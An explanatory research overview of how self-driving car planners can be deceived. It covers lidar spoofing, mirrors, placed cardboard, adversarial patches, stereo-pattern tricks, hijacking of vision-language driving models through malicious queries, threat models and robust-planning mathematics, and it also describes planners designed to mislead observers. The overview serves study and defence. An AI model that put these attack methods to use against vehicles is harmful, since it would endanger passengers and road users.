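# Deception attacks on the planning systems of self-driving cars

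## How a self-driving car plans, and how its planner can be deceived

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where to go, when to stop and which path to follow. It relies entirely on information that other parts of the system compile from sensors, maps and sometimes radio messages, so a person who can alter that information, or rearrange the street itself, can alter the plan. Researchers have done this with lasers, mirrors, cardboard boxes, projected patterns and ordinary driving.

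### From a parked van to a path

When a self-driving car on a city street comes up behind a delivery van stopped half in its lane, three kinds of sensor detect the van. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives its shape and position. Cameras give its colour and lettering, and radar gives its speed, even through heavy rain, fog or dust. In its post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the driverless taxi company Waymo treats this combination as indispensable, partly because the sensors back each other up.

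Perception, the next stage, turns this data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form of this list. A detection model draws a three-dimensional box around each object in the cloud of lidar points and gives the box coordinates, dimensions, a heading and a confidence score. A tracking model then links the boxes from one moment to the next. After this stage, the system represents the van only as a few numbers, including its speed of zero.

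The *Perception component design* document for Autoware, an open-source driving system, lists three further outputs that go to the planner: the bare positions of obstacle points, the state of each traffic light, and a grid that marks blind spots. That grid should include the space in front of the van, where a pedestrian could step out unseen.

Trajectory prediction forecasts where nearby vehicles and people will move in the next few seconds. In Lou and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, X is the position, speed, acceleration and heading of every road user over the last few time steps, and the forecast is Y = predict(X). The planner then computes the car's path as P = plan(X₀, Y), where X₀ is the road users' current state. Y should show the van staying where it is. If an error in X makes Y show the van pulling out, P changes even though nothing on the street has moved.

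The planner usually has three layers: a route layer, a behavioural layer and a path layer. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the typical industrial design, and Autoware's *Planning component design* specifies what each layer passes to the next. The route layer produces a sequence of lanes on the map from start to destination, and can leave open which of several parallel lanes to use. The behavioural layer decides whether to stop, go, change lane or pull round a van. It passes on a rough path, with points about a metre apart, and the boundaries of the area where the car may drive. The path layer computes the final trajectory within those boundaries, usually ten seconds long, with a position, speed and acceleration for every tenth of a second. A validation step checks the trajectory before the control system turns it into steering, throttle and brake movements.

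The behavioural layer makes most of the important decisions about the van. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* shows how a rule-based planner decides whether a vehicle is parked. The module checks whether the vehicle has stopped. It also compares how far the vehicle has pulled over with how far it could have, and counts it as parked above a set ratio. Near a traffic light or a crosswalk, a stopped vehicle may only be waiting, so the module can also consider how long it has stood still. The module assumes that nobody parks inside an intersection.

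Once the van has passed these checks, the module plans a sideways shift. With the sample settings, it keeps at least 0.7 metres from a parked vehicle but only 0.2 metres from one that has just stopped, because someone may open a door or get out of a parked one. The car signals, checks the lane it needs to use, and waits behind the van if that lane is too busy. These rules are reasonable, but their thresholds are fixed and the code is public, so a person who arranges the street can put a scene on either side of them.

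The same module also reduces the effect of sensor noise, which is measurement error that does not depend on what the planner is about to do or on anyone's goal. It draws a rectangle around the van and holds it steady from one planning cycle to the next, so that small jumps in the van's reported position do not disturb the planned path. This works well for errors that change rapidly, but it does not remove an error that someone deliberately holds constant.

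### Planners that learn the whole task

An end-to-end planner merges these stages into one learned model that produces a driving path directly from camera or other sensor data. It plans a path round a parked van because human drivers in its training data drove round vans; no line of its code defines a parked vehicle. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes the appeal of this design to the information lost between separate stages, since a perception system can score well on detecting objects and still miss what the planner needs. However, engineers find it harder to locate the cause of a failure in an end-to-end planner. A jointly trained model can also learn shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own speed and the route instruction while making little use of the camera images.

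The label "end-to-end" covers a wide range of designs. Guan and colleagues apply it to any system whose training targets the final driving behaviour, even if the system uses object lists or maps internally. Other designs are only partly end-to-end. Autoware, for example, now offers a learned planner that still gets tracked objects, the map and the traffic lights from separate components. In 2022 Wan and colleagues described learned planners as experimental and hand-written rules as the norm in industry, but that description is now dated.

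According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a learned model now generates trajectories for the company's cars. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another part, a vision-language model (trained on images and text together), interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that Tesla and the British developer Wayve describe much the same approach.

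Waymo rejects the pure form, which goes from pixels to steering commands, as a black box. It keeps explicit objects and road elements in the model and runs a separate validation layer, which checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer should catch a bad path through a scene that the system has perceived correctly, but it is less clear how much it helps when the system has perceived the scene wrongly. According to the 2025 post, the explicit objects make the safety checks possible. Those objects come from the same model that proposes the path, so a false one could distort both the plan and the check.

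### What counts as deception

A deceptive input is anything a person arranges in the world or in the data to get the planner to make a decision that serves that person. Taken literally, this definition would include a concrete block in the middle of the road, so it helps to separate three situations.

In one kind of deception, the car acts on false information about its surroundings. Its list of objects may include a van that is not there or omit one that is. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nassi and colleagues caused such errors by projecting images of people and traffic signs onto roads and flat surfaces. The car's forecast of how objects will move can also be false. Lou and colleagues put pieces of cardboard around a parked car, which made the driving software predict that the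 parked car was about to move.

In another kind of attack, the car perceives the scene correctly, but the attacker has chosen one that triggers a bad rule in the planner. Wan and colleagues found that cardboard boxes lying entirely off the road could make open-source planners stop permanently on an empty street. The planners made this mistake even though perception had located the boxes correctly.

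A car that stops because the same boxes block its lane has not been deceived, since a human driver would stop too. Wan and colleagues exclude this case from their search by defining "planning invariants", which are constraints, drawn from common driving norms, on where the added objects may be. A sound planner should not give up its decision when the objects are within those limits. A box well clear of the lane satisfies the constraint, so a car that stops for it has a flaw. Where "well clear" begins is a judgment about good driving, and any count of such flaws depends on it.

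Deception differs from accident in intent, but the mechanism can be the same. A box that fell off a lorry can affect the planner in the same way as one left by an attacker. But an attacker, as Wan and colleagues point out, can choose the time and place, and so turn a rare nuisance into a car stopped outside a fire station or on a motorway ramp.

### How deceptive inputs reach the car

An attacker can fire laser pulses at a lidar so that it records points where there is nothing. Mirrors can have a similar effect without electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect a lidar's own beams, creating phantom obstacles and hiding real ones, and showed that the errors led to hazardous driving behaviour in Autoware. Such an attack affects the car's driving only if the errors persist through several later stages of processing. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks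 through to the vehicle's behaviour, gives the conditions for each step. Laser pulses that hide an object lead to a collision only if lidar dominates when the system combines its sensor data, and if the interference is nearly continuous and takes effect close to the target.

*False positions and messages.* Many cars work out where they are by matching lidar scans to one another or to a map. An attacker can shift the match by injecting false points into the scans, and the car then follows a correct path from the wrong place. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used this method to push a moving vehicle off its planned path with each of three major localisation algorithms. The attack was harder in cities, which have many real features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this by injecting patterns that change over time. It also introduced a defence that compares the car's motion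 as estimated from lidar with readings from its inertial sensors.

Some experimental systems let cars share lidar data so that each can detect objects round corners, which gives attackers another way to deceive them. Zhang and colleagues, as summarised by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, showed that a participant who fabricates data can make another car perceive false objects or miss real ones at chosen places.

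*Placed objects.* An attacker can cause a false forecast by placing objects, such as the cardboard around the parked car. In a trial with a real test car, the system falsely predicted that the parked car would cross the test car's path, so the planner braked suddenly.

The behaviour of other road users can deceive a planner. Wan and colleagues describe a planner that gave up a lane change it needed because of a vehicle driving behind the car, even though that vehicle was not going to change lanes.

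*Images and text.* An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed image computed to change a model's output when it appears in a camera's view. Guo and colleagues, whose work is also in the taxonomy, disguised a patch as an advertisement on the back of a truck, and the following car's cruise control failed to detect the truck or overestimated its distance. Vision-language models can also be attacked through written and spoken language. *BadDreamer* (2026) cites earlier work in which malicious queries or tampered visual prompts took over a driving system's control outputs.

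Some deceptive images don't have to target a trained model. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports a weakness in stereo cameras, which estimate depth from two lenses set a short distance apart. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, so the size of the shift gives the distance. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeating patterns cause errors. For a point x in the left picture, the algorithm searches for the shift d with the lowest mismatch C(x, d). If the surface has a pattern that repeats every s pixels, then C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n. Several shifts therefore fit about equally well, and each corresponds to a different distance.

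The Florida team, led by Sara Rampazzi and working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made the perception system underestimate the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. The team found the same weakness in multiple sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and says that a small, well-placed pattern can cause the error.

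Repeated patterns do not always work, however. When *DepthVanish* tested a simple repeated pattern on a small patch seven metres away, the system estimated the distance at 7.1 metres. The same weakness can also cause errors without an attacker, for instance at a fence with regular slats, which is why Rampazzi calls it a safety problem. Her group tested two kinds of defence in simulation and on a real vehicle: conventional software that recognises repeated patterns and avoids the wrong match, and AI models modified to respond differently to such patterns.

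### Attackers and tests

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker has four possible aims: a crash, a stoppage, a delay or a diversion. In a stoppage, also called semantic denial of service, the car stands still or abandons a manoeuvre although the road is clear. A delay makes the journey longer or costlier. *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) treats this as raising the cost of the plan, up to the point where the vehicle never arrives. A diversion takes the car off its path or to another destination. These aims overlap in practice, because a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers anyone following it. Lou and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to harm a particular person, sabotage a competitor's reputation or cause traffic jams.

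An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, in which they can inspect the inside of the system, to black-box access, in which they cannot. Vie and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who knows only where the vehicle is and where it is going. Lou and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detection, tracking and prediction models in full but receives no live data from the victim's sensors. Full knowledge of the models is a strong assumption for a commercial car, though an attacker could reverse-engineer an identical vehicle, or download the software if it is open source. Finding a flaw may also require far more knowledge than exploiting it. Wan and colleagues needed the planner's source code for their search, but someone who knows the result needs only some boxes to carry out the attack.

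Evidence that an attack fools a model is weaker than evidence that it changes how a car drives. Wang and colleagues, also covered in the taxonomy, found that existing attacks on object detectors often didn't affect the vehicle's driving, largely because their designers had ignored braking limits, steering rates and the position of the sensors. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues included only studies that report what the vehicle did, and 21 of the 50 papers they read in full qualified.

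The type of test matters for the same reason. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path, but the recorded scene does not react to it. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what it senses next, so an error can grow, or it can disappear as the car gets closer and has a better view. Whether a deceptive input succeeds often depends on which of these happens. NAVSIM, one hybrid of the two, takes a single path from the planner and simulates the car following it for four seconds among recorded vehicles that do not react.

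Closed-loop results can also mislead. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end planners, and found that its default controller often replaces the model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. When this substitution was switched off on a ten-route subset, the driving score of one well-known planner, UniAD, fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of another, VAD, stayed at about 52. A dummy that ignored its sensors and followed the route at a constant speed scored 48.57 under the default settings. An attack on the cameras of a planner tested this way could therefore look harmless only because the controller was doing much of the steering.

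## Who studies deception of planners, and where the work came from

Research on deceiving planners comes from four communities: control theory, computer security, machine learning and robotics, and automated planning. They started with different questions. They share some terms, including "deception", but do not always mean the same thing by them.

### False data in control systems

The term "deception attack" comes from control theory. *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems*, a 2008 paper by Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry at Berkeley, discusses power grids, pipelines and waterworks, where a controller reads sensors and sends commands to machines. Engineers had mostly protected these systems against random faults. But in 2000, a former employee of a contractor sent false control signals to a sewage system in Queensland. The operators at first suspected a leak in the pipes, and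 he made 46 reported attacks before he was caught.

Cárdenas and colleagues start from a standard model of a physical system:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ and yₖ = Cxₖ

Here x is the state of the system at step k, u is the controller's command, w is random disturbance and y is the set of sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C describe how the state evolves, how commands affect it and what the sensors measure. In a deception attack, the controller receives a false ỹ in place of y, or the machinery receives a false ũ in place of u. The value, the time of the measurement or the identity of the sender can be false. If a sensor measures xᵢ directly, the attack adds −xᵢ + βᵢ to the reading, which cancels the true value and leaves βᵢ, a number the attacker chooses. A denial-of-service attack adds only −xᵢ, so no information gets through.

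Later authors kept this definition and applied it to new systems. Choraria, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal deception attack on networked vehicular cyber physical systems*, applied it to vehicles that share sensor data over a network. They also included physical tampering, such as putting a heater next to a temperature sensor. Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Layer of Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied attacks on the supervisor, the layer that makes discrete decisions, which is roughly the job of a car's behavioural planner. Their attacker controls some of the sensor readings and uses them to lead the supervisor into a damaging state without being detected.

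The control-theory definition of deception requires false data, so it covers laser pulses that create phantom obstacles but not the cardboard boxes used by Wan and colleagues, which the car's perception system reported correctly. "Denial of service" also has a different meaning in control theory, where the attack keeps data from arriving. In a semantic denial of service, the car receives all the data and stops anyway.

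### Exploitable flaws and rare scenes

Computer security researchers look for flaws that an attacker could exploit, so they begin with a threat model. A group at the University of California, Irvine, has done much of the work on planners, including the research by Wan and colleagues. Researchers at City University of Hong Kong and the University at Buffalo worked together on the cardboard attack on trajectory prediction. Other security groups are at Purdue, Johns Hopkins and UC Santa Cruz, and in Tallinn.

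Machine-learning and robotics researchers, including groups at the University of Michigan, NVIDIA and the British developer Five AI, study how a model behaves when its input changes. In *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness. Adversarial robustness means predictions stay reliable under small changes chosen to do the most harm. Natural robustness concerns changes that obey the physics of a real vehicle and look like normal driving. The distinction matters to an attacker because a car that moves unnaturally could reveal the attack.

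This community also generates dangerous scenes, because recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few. A generated crash reveals little about a driving system if no driver could have avoided it. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore checks whether each collision is attributable to the system under test, using reference models of driving, the main one based on a United Nations standard for a competent and careful driver. Wan and colleagues' planning invariants similarly provide a standard of good driving for deciding what counts as a failure. However, the "adversary" in a generated scene is a search method, and the scene doesn't have to be one that a person could stage, so a high crash rate in such a test doesn't measure what a real attacker could do.

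Researchers in automated planning work at a more abstract level, where a planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of possible actions and a goal. Vie and colleagues study how an attacker can alter the problem so that even a correct planner produces an inefficient plan. A defender can use the same methods. In *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023), the defender influences an intruder who does not know that the defender exists.

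### When the planner does the deceiving

In automated planning, "deceptive planning" usually means that the planner does the deceiving, by choosing a path that hides its goal from an observer. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) uses the term in this sense. Its observer watches passively and assumes that everyone takes the best route, so an exaggerated or ambiguous detour can mislead the observer.

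*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) summarises Masters and Sardina's standard formulation. An observer assigns a probability to each possible destination based on the vehicle's movements so far. A step is deceptive if the real destination is not the most probable. Every path has a last deceptive point, after which the real destination is the most probable. Within a certain distance of the destination, deception is no longer worth the effort and the vehicle should drive straight there.

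One example of deceptive planning is a delivery drone that conceals who is receiving a parcel. Nichols (2022), in *Leveraging Adversarial Machine Learning Techniques for Deceptive Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, gave a planner a model of the observer, a neural network trained on near-optimal paths. As the planner builds a path, it scores each segment on its length and how much it would mislead the observer. In simulations with a simplified vehicle, the observer's accuracy fell from 46% on near-optimal paths to 10% on deceptive ones, and the deceptive paths stayed within 16% of the optimal length. That observer did not account for deception. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies the harder case of an observer that learns from one journey to the next.

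The drone's planner works as its designer intended to deceive an observer, whereas attacks on self-driving cars deceive the planner itself. Some of the mathematics of concealment and inference could still apply to both.

### Why planning came after perception

The first work on attacking self-driving AI was about cameras. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers, nearly all from 2017 to 2021. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security.) The earliest of these papers argued that adversarial images were not a concern for moving cars. Two papers in 2018 then showed that physical objects could fool object detection, and the field grew quickly.

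More than 86% of the work in the review targeted perception, and none of it targeted prediction or planning in cars built from separate modules. That figure is zero partly because four attack papers on end-to-end models were counted separately.

One reason for this order is that someone at the roadside can reach a camera or lidar directly, but usually has to go through perception to reach the planner. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, likewise described the sensing layer as the natural target. Another reason is that researchers already knew how to compute small pixel changes that fool an image classifier, and a printed patch is a direct adaptation of that technique. Altered surface textures accounted for half of all the attacks in the 2022 review.

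Many attacks on neural networks calculate how a small change in the input changes the output, then repeat the calculation to find a more harmful input. This method did not suit the industrial planners of the time, which were mostly hand-written rules with discrete outputs such as "stop" or "go". Most small changes to the scene leave such a decision unchanged, so the calculation does not show which change to try next. Wan and colleagues therefore had to devise their own measure of how close a planner was to making the wrong decision. It is also difficult to prove that the planner is at fault when perception may have supplied bad data.

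Because research started with perception, only about a quarter of the work that Shen and colleagues reviewed tested the effect on the car's driving. For camera-based object detection, the share was 7.4%. In comparable research on drones, every attack paper tested the whole system. The review cites an estimate that an attack could fool a camera's object detector 98% of the time and still fail to disturb object tracking, the next stage.

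Wan and colleagues filled part of this gap in 2022, and described their work as the first search for security flaws specific to planning. Earlier tools had already found planning errors, but they tested whole systems, looked only for overly aggressive driving and did not model an attacker. Several of the same Irvine researchers wrote the review that identified the gap.

Machine-learning researchers published attacks on trajectory prediction in 2022, and security researchers followed in 2023 with driving manoeuvres designed to make an autonomous vehicle fail. Yet in 2024 Lou and colleagues noted only "a few studies" of physical attacks on motion planning, and discussed only the one by Wan and colleagues. In August 2025, a doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, *Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving*, found that the effects of perception attacks on prediction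 and planning had received limited attention, and that these modules did not check the data from perception.

By 2026 the subject had a recognised place in the literature. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots, vehicles and other physical AI systems, has a separate section on trajectory planning. That section names 15 works on adversarial attacks, while the survey's table for visual perception alone lists 29. Fewer than 15 concern deception, because several are generators of dangerous scenes for stress-testing. The survey identifies only two as physical attacks on planners.

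### Shared tools and meeting places

Much of this research uses the same few tools. Autoware and Apollo, which comes from the Chinese company Baidu, are complete open-source driving systems, while openpilot is open-source driver assistance for consumer cars. Wan and colleagues ran planners from Apollo and Autoware with the driving simulator LGSVL. CARLA, an open-source simulator with detailed city streets, was the most popular among the driving-system testers studied in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025).

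Other researchers use recorded traffic. Lou and colleagues used nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving data, alongside their test car. *Off the Rails* (2026) used NAVSIM to test attacks on four planners built on generative models. Bench2Drive provides 220 routes for closed-loop tests, with varied weather and traffic.

Cost explains much of the choice to test in simulation. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable research vehicle at about $250,000, not including a test site, and staging crashes is dangerous. *AD²* (2026), which tested attacks on two publicly released end-to-end models, cites expense as a reason for staying in simulation. In the 2025 testing study, 62% of the academic researchers used simulation platforms, while 53% of the industry practitioners focused on real-world tests. Shared platforms could narrow this gap. *MetAdv* (2025), for instance, can pass commands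 from a simulation to a physical vehicle.

Security researchers favour the NDSS and USENIX Security symposiums, while the 2022 attacks on trajectory prediction appeared at the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ECCV. *SafePlanner* (2026), a method for testing planners, cites papers from both communities. In the 2022 review, about a fifth of the papers from security conferences had public code, compared with more than half of those from computer vision and machine learning. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to hardware, since a laser rig is harder to share than a program. An outsider may therefore find it easier to repeat an attack on a model than one on a sensor.

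### From open-source systems to commercial cars

Open-source systems let researchers read the code, confirm the cause of a failure and repeat the test. However, the test establishes the failure only in that software. A flawed rule in Apollo's planner shows that competent engineers can write such a rule, but not that Waymo's engineers did. Some open-source systems are also more closely related to commercial cars than others. Apollo is the basis of Baidu's robotaxi service, according to Deng and colleagues, though the public code may differ from what the taxis run.

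Outsiders can seldom tell from watching a commercial car whether its planner caused a failure. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that stayed stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The car's display showed the objects correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, but they could not confirm this without an official explanation.

The broadest test on commercial vehicles concerns traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at NDSS in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from best-selling US brands against published attacks that hide a sign from a camera. They first reproduced the attacks on research models, with success rates close to or above the published ones. On the commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle had no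 effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

The main reason they identified was that these cars store each detected sign and its position until they have driven past it, which the earlier research had not considered. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it hides the sign throughout only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. The stored detections help an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because one success is enough.

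Commercial cars can thus be much harder to deceive than research models, but the result does not show that they are safe in general. The attacks that worked succeeded every time against certain functions, including one attack whose original paper had reported a success rate below 20% on unfamiliar models. Wang and colleagues also tested sign recognition rather than planning. A planner has different memory and safety margins, so nobody can infer its weaknesses from the speed limits shown on a dashboard.

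*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a shift in consumer cars towards end-to-end driving, led by Tesla, with Rivian and Mercedes expected to follow during 2026. Flaws in hand-written rules may have no equivalent in these systems. Attacks on learned planners become more relevant, but the evidence for them still comes mostly from public models. *Beyond Crash* (2026), in which one vehicle's display steers another off its route, was tested on Bench2Drive and then physically on indoor tracks with a Donkey Car, a small hobby vehicle with a Raspberry Pi computer and one camera.

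## How a deceiver differs from a noisy sensor

No sensor is exact, and engineers have reliable methods for planning with readings that are slightly wrong. These methods assume that errors occur by chance, in a pattern that stays the same whatever the planner does. A deceiver chooses the errors, often after studying the planner, so the planner has to solve a different mathematical problem.

### Two planning problems

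A policy, written π, is the rule by which a planner turns what it observes into actions. Let e stand for all the errors in the planner's information during one drive. Let V(π, e) be the value of that drive, with progress as a gain and collisions and delays as losses. Under sensor noise, e follows a fixed probability distribution D, and the planner looks for the policy with the best average result:

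maximise over π: the expected value of V(π, e), where e follows D

Alternatively, the planner makes as much progress as it can while keeping the probability of a collision within a limit, Pr(collision) ≤ δ. In both versions, it can ignore an error that is rare enough.

Against a deceiver, the planner needs to know which errors the attacker can produce. If U is the set of those errors, worst-case planning means:

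maximise over π: the minimum of V(π, e) over all e in U

The distribution D no longer appears, so an error in U that causes a crash counts in full, even if it is very unlikely to occur by chance.

The minimum is inside the maximum because the attacker chooses e after the policy is fixed. This is realistic for a fleet of cars that all run the same software between updates, since an attacker can study one car and then deceive another.

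*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a small abstract problem in which the timing of the attacker's choice matters a great deal. In driving terms, a car has two routes, and an opponent can block one of them each day. If the car always takes the same route, the opponent blocks it every time. If the car chooses by coin toss, and the opponent knows this but cannot see the result, half the trips get through. If the opponent can wait until the car has committed to a route, no trips get through.

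The car does much better against an opponent who has to block one route permanently. It finds out on the first day which route is open and takes that one from then on. Learning from experience therefore helps against a fixed fault, such as a badly mounted camera, but in this problem it doesn't help against an opponent who chooses again each day which route to block.

It is sensible for a car to choose between routes at random, but few people would want it to decide at random whether to stop at a crosswalk. Grand-Clément notes that randomised decisions can be hard to explain to practitioners, for example in medicine.

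### Which model describes which attacker

Most formal work on planning under uncertainty starts from the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The planner knows the current state and these probabilities. Researchers have relaxed those assumptions in several ways, and each resulting model either suits a different kind of attacker or doesn't suit any.

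In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the planner cannot see the state directly. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, give the example of a self-driving car approaching an intersection. It has a camera to read the traffic light and an audio sensor to detect an ambulance, but weather, obstructions and background noise can interfere. The planner therefore keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation o:

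b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o when the true state is s′. It can model a noisy sensor with known error rates, or an attacker who always follows one known rule. But a deceiver chooses the rule based on the planner's policy, so no single O is correct for every policy the planner might choose.

In a robust Markov decision process, the planner sees the true state but does not know exactly how the world will respond to its actions. It knows only that P belongs to an uncertainty set, and it prepares for the worst P in that set. Satia and Lave studied this problem in 1973, and two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, made an important version of it tractable. As *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) recounts, they let the worst case vary independently for each pair of state and action, an assumption called rectangularity.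 The planner can then work out the value of each state from the values of its successors:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [r + γV(s′)]

The set 𝒫(s, a) contains the allowed probabilities for state s and action a, r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Without such an assumption, the problem is NP-hard even for convex sets, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), so nobody expects an efficient method that works in every case.

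A rectangular set lets the opponent make a street slippery exactly where the car brakes and dry everywhere else, whereas rain makes the whole street slippery. The resulting plan can therefore be more cautious than the real uncertainty requires. The model fits mistaken assumptions about the world, such as how hard the car can brake or how readily other drivers give way. It also fits an attacker who changes these conditions, for instance by pouring oil on the road, but not one who falsifies sensor readings.

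*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which models an attacker who alters what the planner observes. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the planner a false state ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of allowed substitutes. The planner chooses its action based on ν(s), but the result of that action depends on s. In one of the paper's examples, a car plans a route from a wrong GPS position and hits a wall. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this model with the robust Markov decision process, because researchers call work on both "robust reinforcement learning".

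Zhang and colleagues showed how to compute the most harmful ν for any fixed policy. Finding the best policy under attack is harder. An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best in every state and never randomises. In their three-state example, an attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces that policy's reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward. They also proved that a single best policy may not exist under attack, because protecting one state can lower the value of another.

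The value lost to deception is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities when an allowed false state replaces the true one. However, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, whereas the values of two policies can never differ by more than 200 times that reward. The limit is therefore informative only if a false state changes the action probabilities by less than about 1%. It is uninformative for a behavioural planner that switches from "go" to "stop" at a threshold, because a false state that crosses the threshold changes them by 100%.

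The set B(s) must also include the false input the attacker uses. A planner that can handle any position error of up to half a metre is not guaranteed to handle a phantom van.

A two-player game can model an attacker who acts in the street. In a stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953, both players see the true state and choose actions, and the next state depends on both choices. This model fits attacks that use cardboard boxes beside the road, another driver's manoeuvres, or a vehicle whose display changes in response to the car behind it. The attacker may also have to act at a particular time. Vie and colleagues distinguish attackers who change the planning problem before the planner starts from those who change it during the journey, some of whom know the vehicle's next step. Such a game need not assume deception. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) cites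 earlier work in which ambiguous movement emerged because it was a player's best strategy.

Many of these games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's loss is the other's gain. That assumption is too pessimistic for some attackers. Someone who wants a robotaxi to stand still does not usually want it to crash, and a planner that prepares for an attacker who wants both may defend against the wrong attack.

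### Three examples in numbers

Suppose a car waits 30 metres behind a van and measures the distance 25 times. Each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The average of n such readings has a standard deviation of 1/√n metres, which is 0.2 metres for 25 readings. Now suppose an attacker adds 1 metre to every reading. The average is then about 31 metres, with the same random error, and further readings only increase the planner's confidence in the wrong distance. A planner that assumes the errors are purely random would calculate the probability of an error of at least 1 metre, or five standard deviations, as about one in 1.7 million.

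A badly calibrated sensor can cause the same constant error as an attacker. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore models a car's perception with both random noise and an unknown bias that changes over time. A bias from bad calibration does not depend on the car's plans, but an attacker can keep the bias at zero while the car checks its sensors and introduce it when the car needs to brake.

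Comparing several sensors helps where averaging one sensor's readings does not. Suppose five sensors measure the distance to the van. Three of them report 29.8, 30.0 and 30.3 metres, and an attacker makes the other two report 5 metres. The mean is 20 metres, about 10 metres too short, but the median is 29.8. At least three of the five readings are always at or below the median, and at least three are at or above it. If only two are corrupted, each of these groups includes an uncorrupted reading, so the median stays within the range of the uncorrupted readings. If the attacker makes a third sensor report 5 metres, the median falls to 5 metres.

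Two liars can still bias the median. If they always report 5 metres, the median equals the lowest of the three honest readings. If those readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the lowest is on average about 0.85 metres too short, and averaging over time does not remove this bias.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, established the general limit for linear systems. They observed that control engineers usually assume either that disturbances stay within known bounds or that they follow a probability distribution, and that an attacker has no reason to do either. They therefore added an attack term to the standard sensor equation:

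yₖ = Cxₖ + eₖ

Each entry of eₖ is zero for an uncorrupted sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one. The set of corrupted sensors is unknown but stays the same over time. The system can recover the true state despite q corrupted sensors only if every pair of different states would produce different uncorrupted readings on more than 2q sensors during the measurement period. If only 2q sensors gave different readings for two states, the attacker could falsify q of them and leave both states equally plausible.

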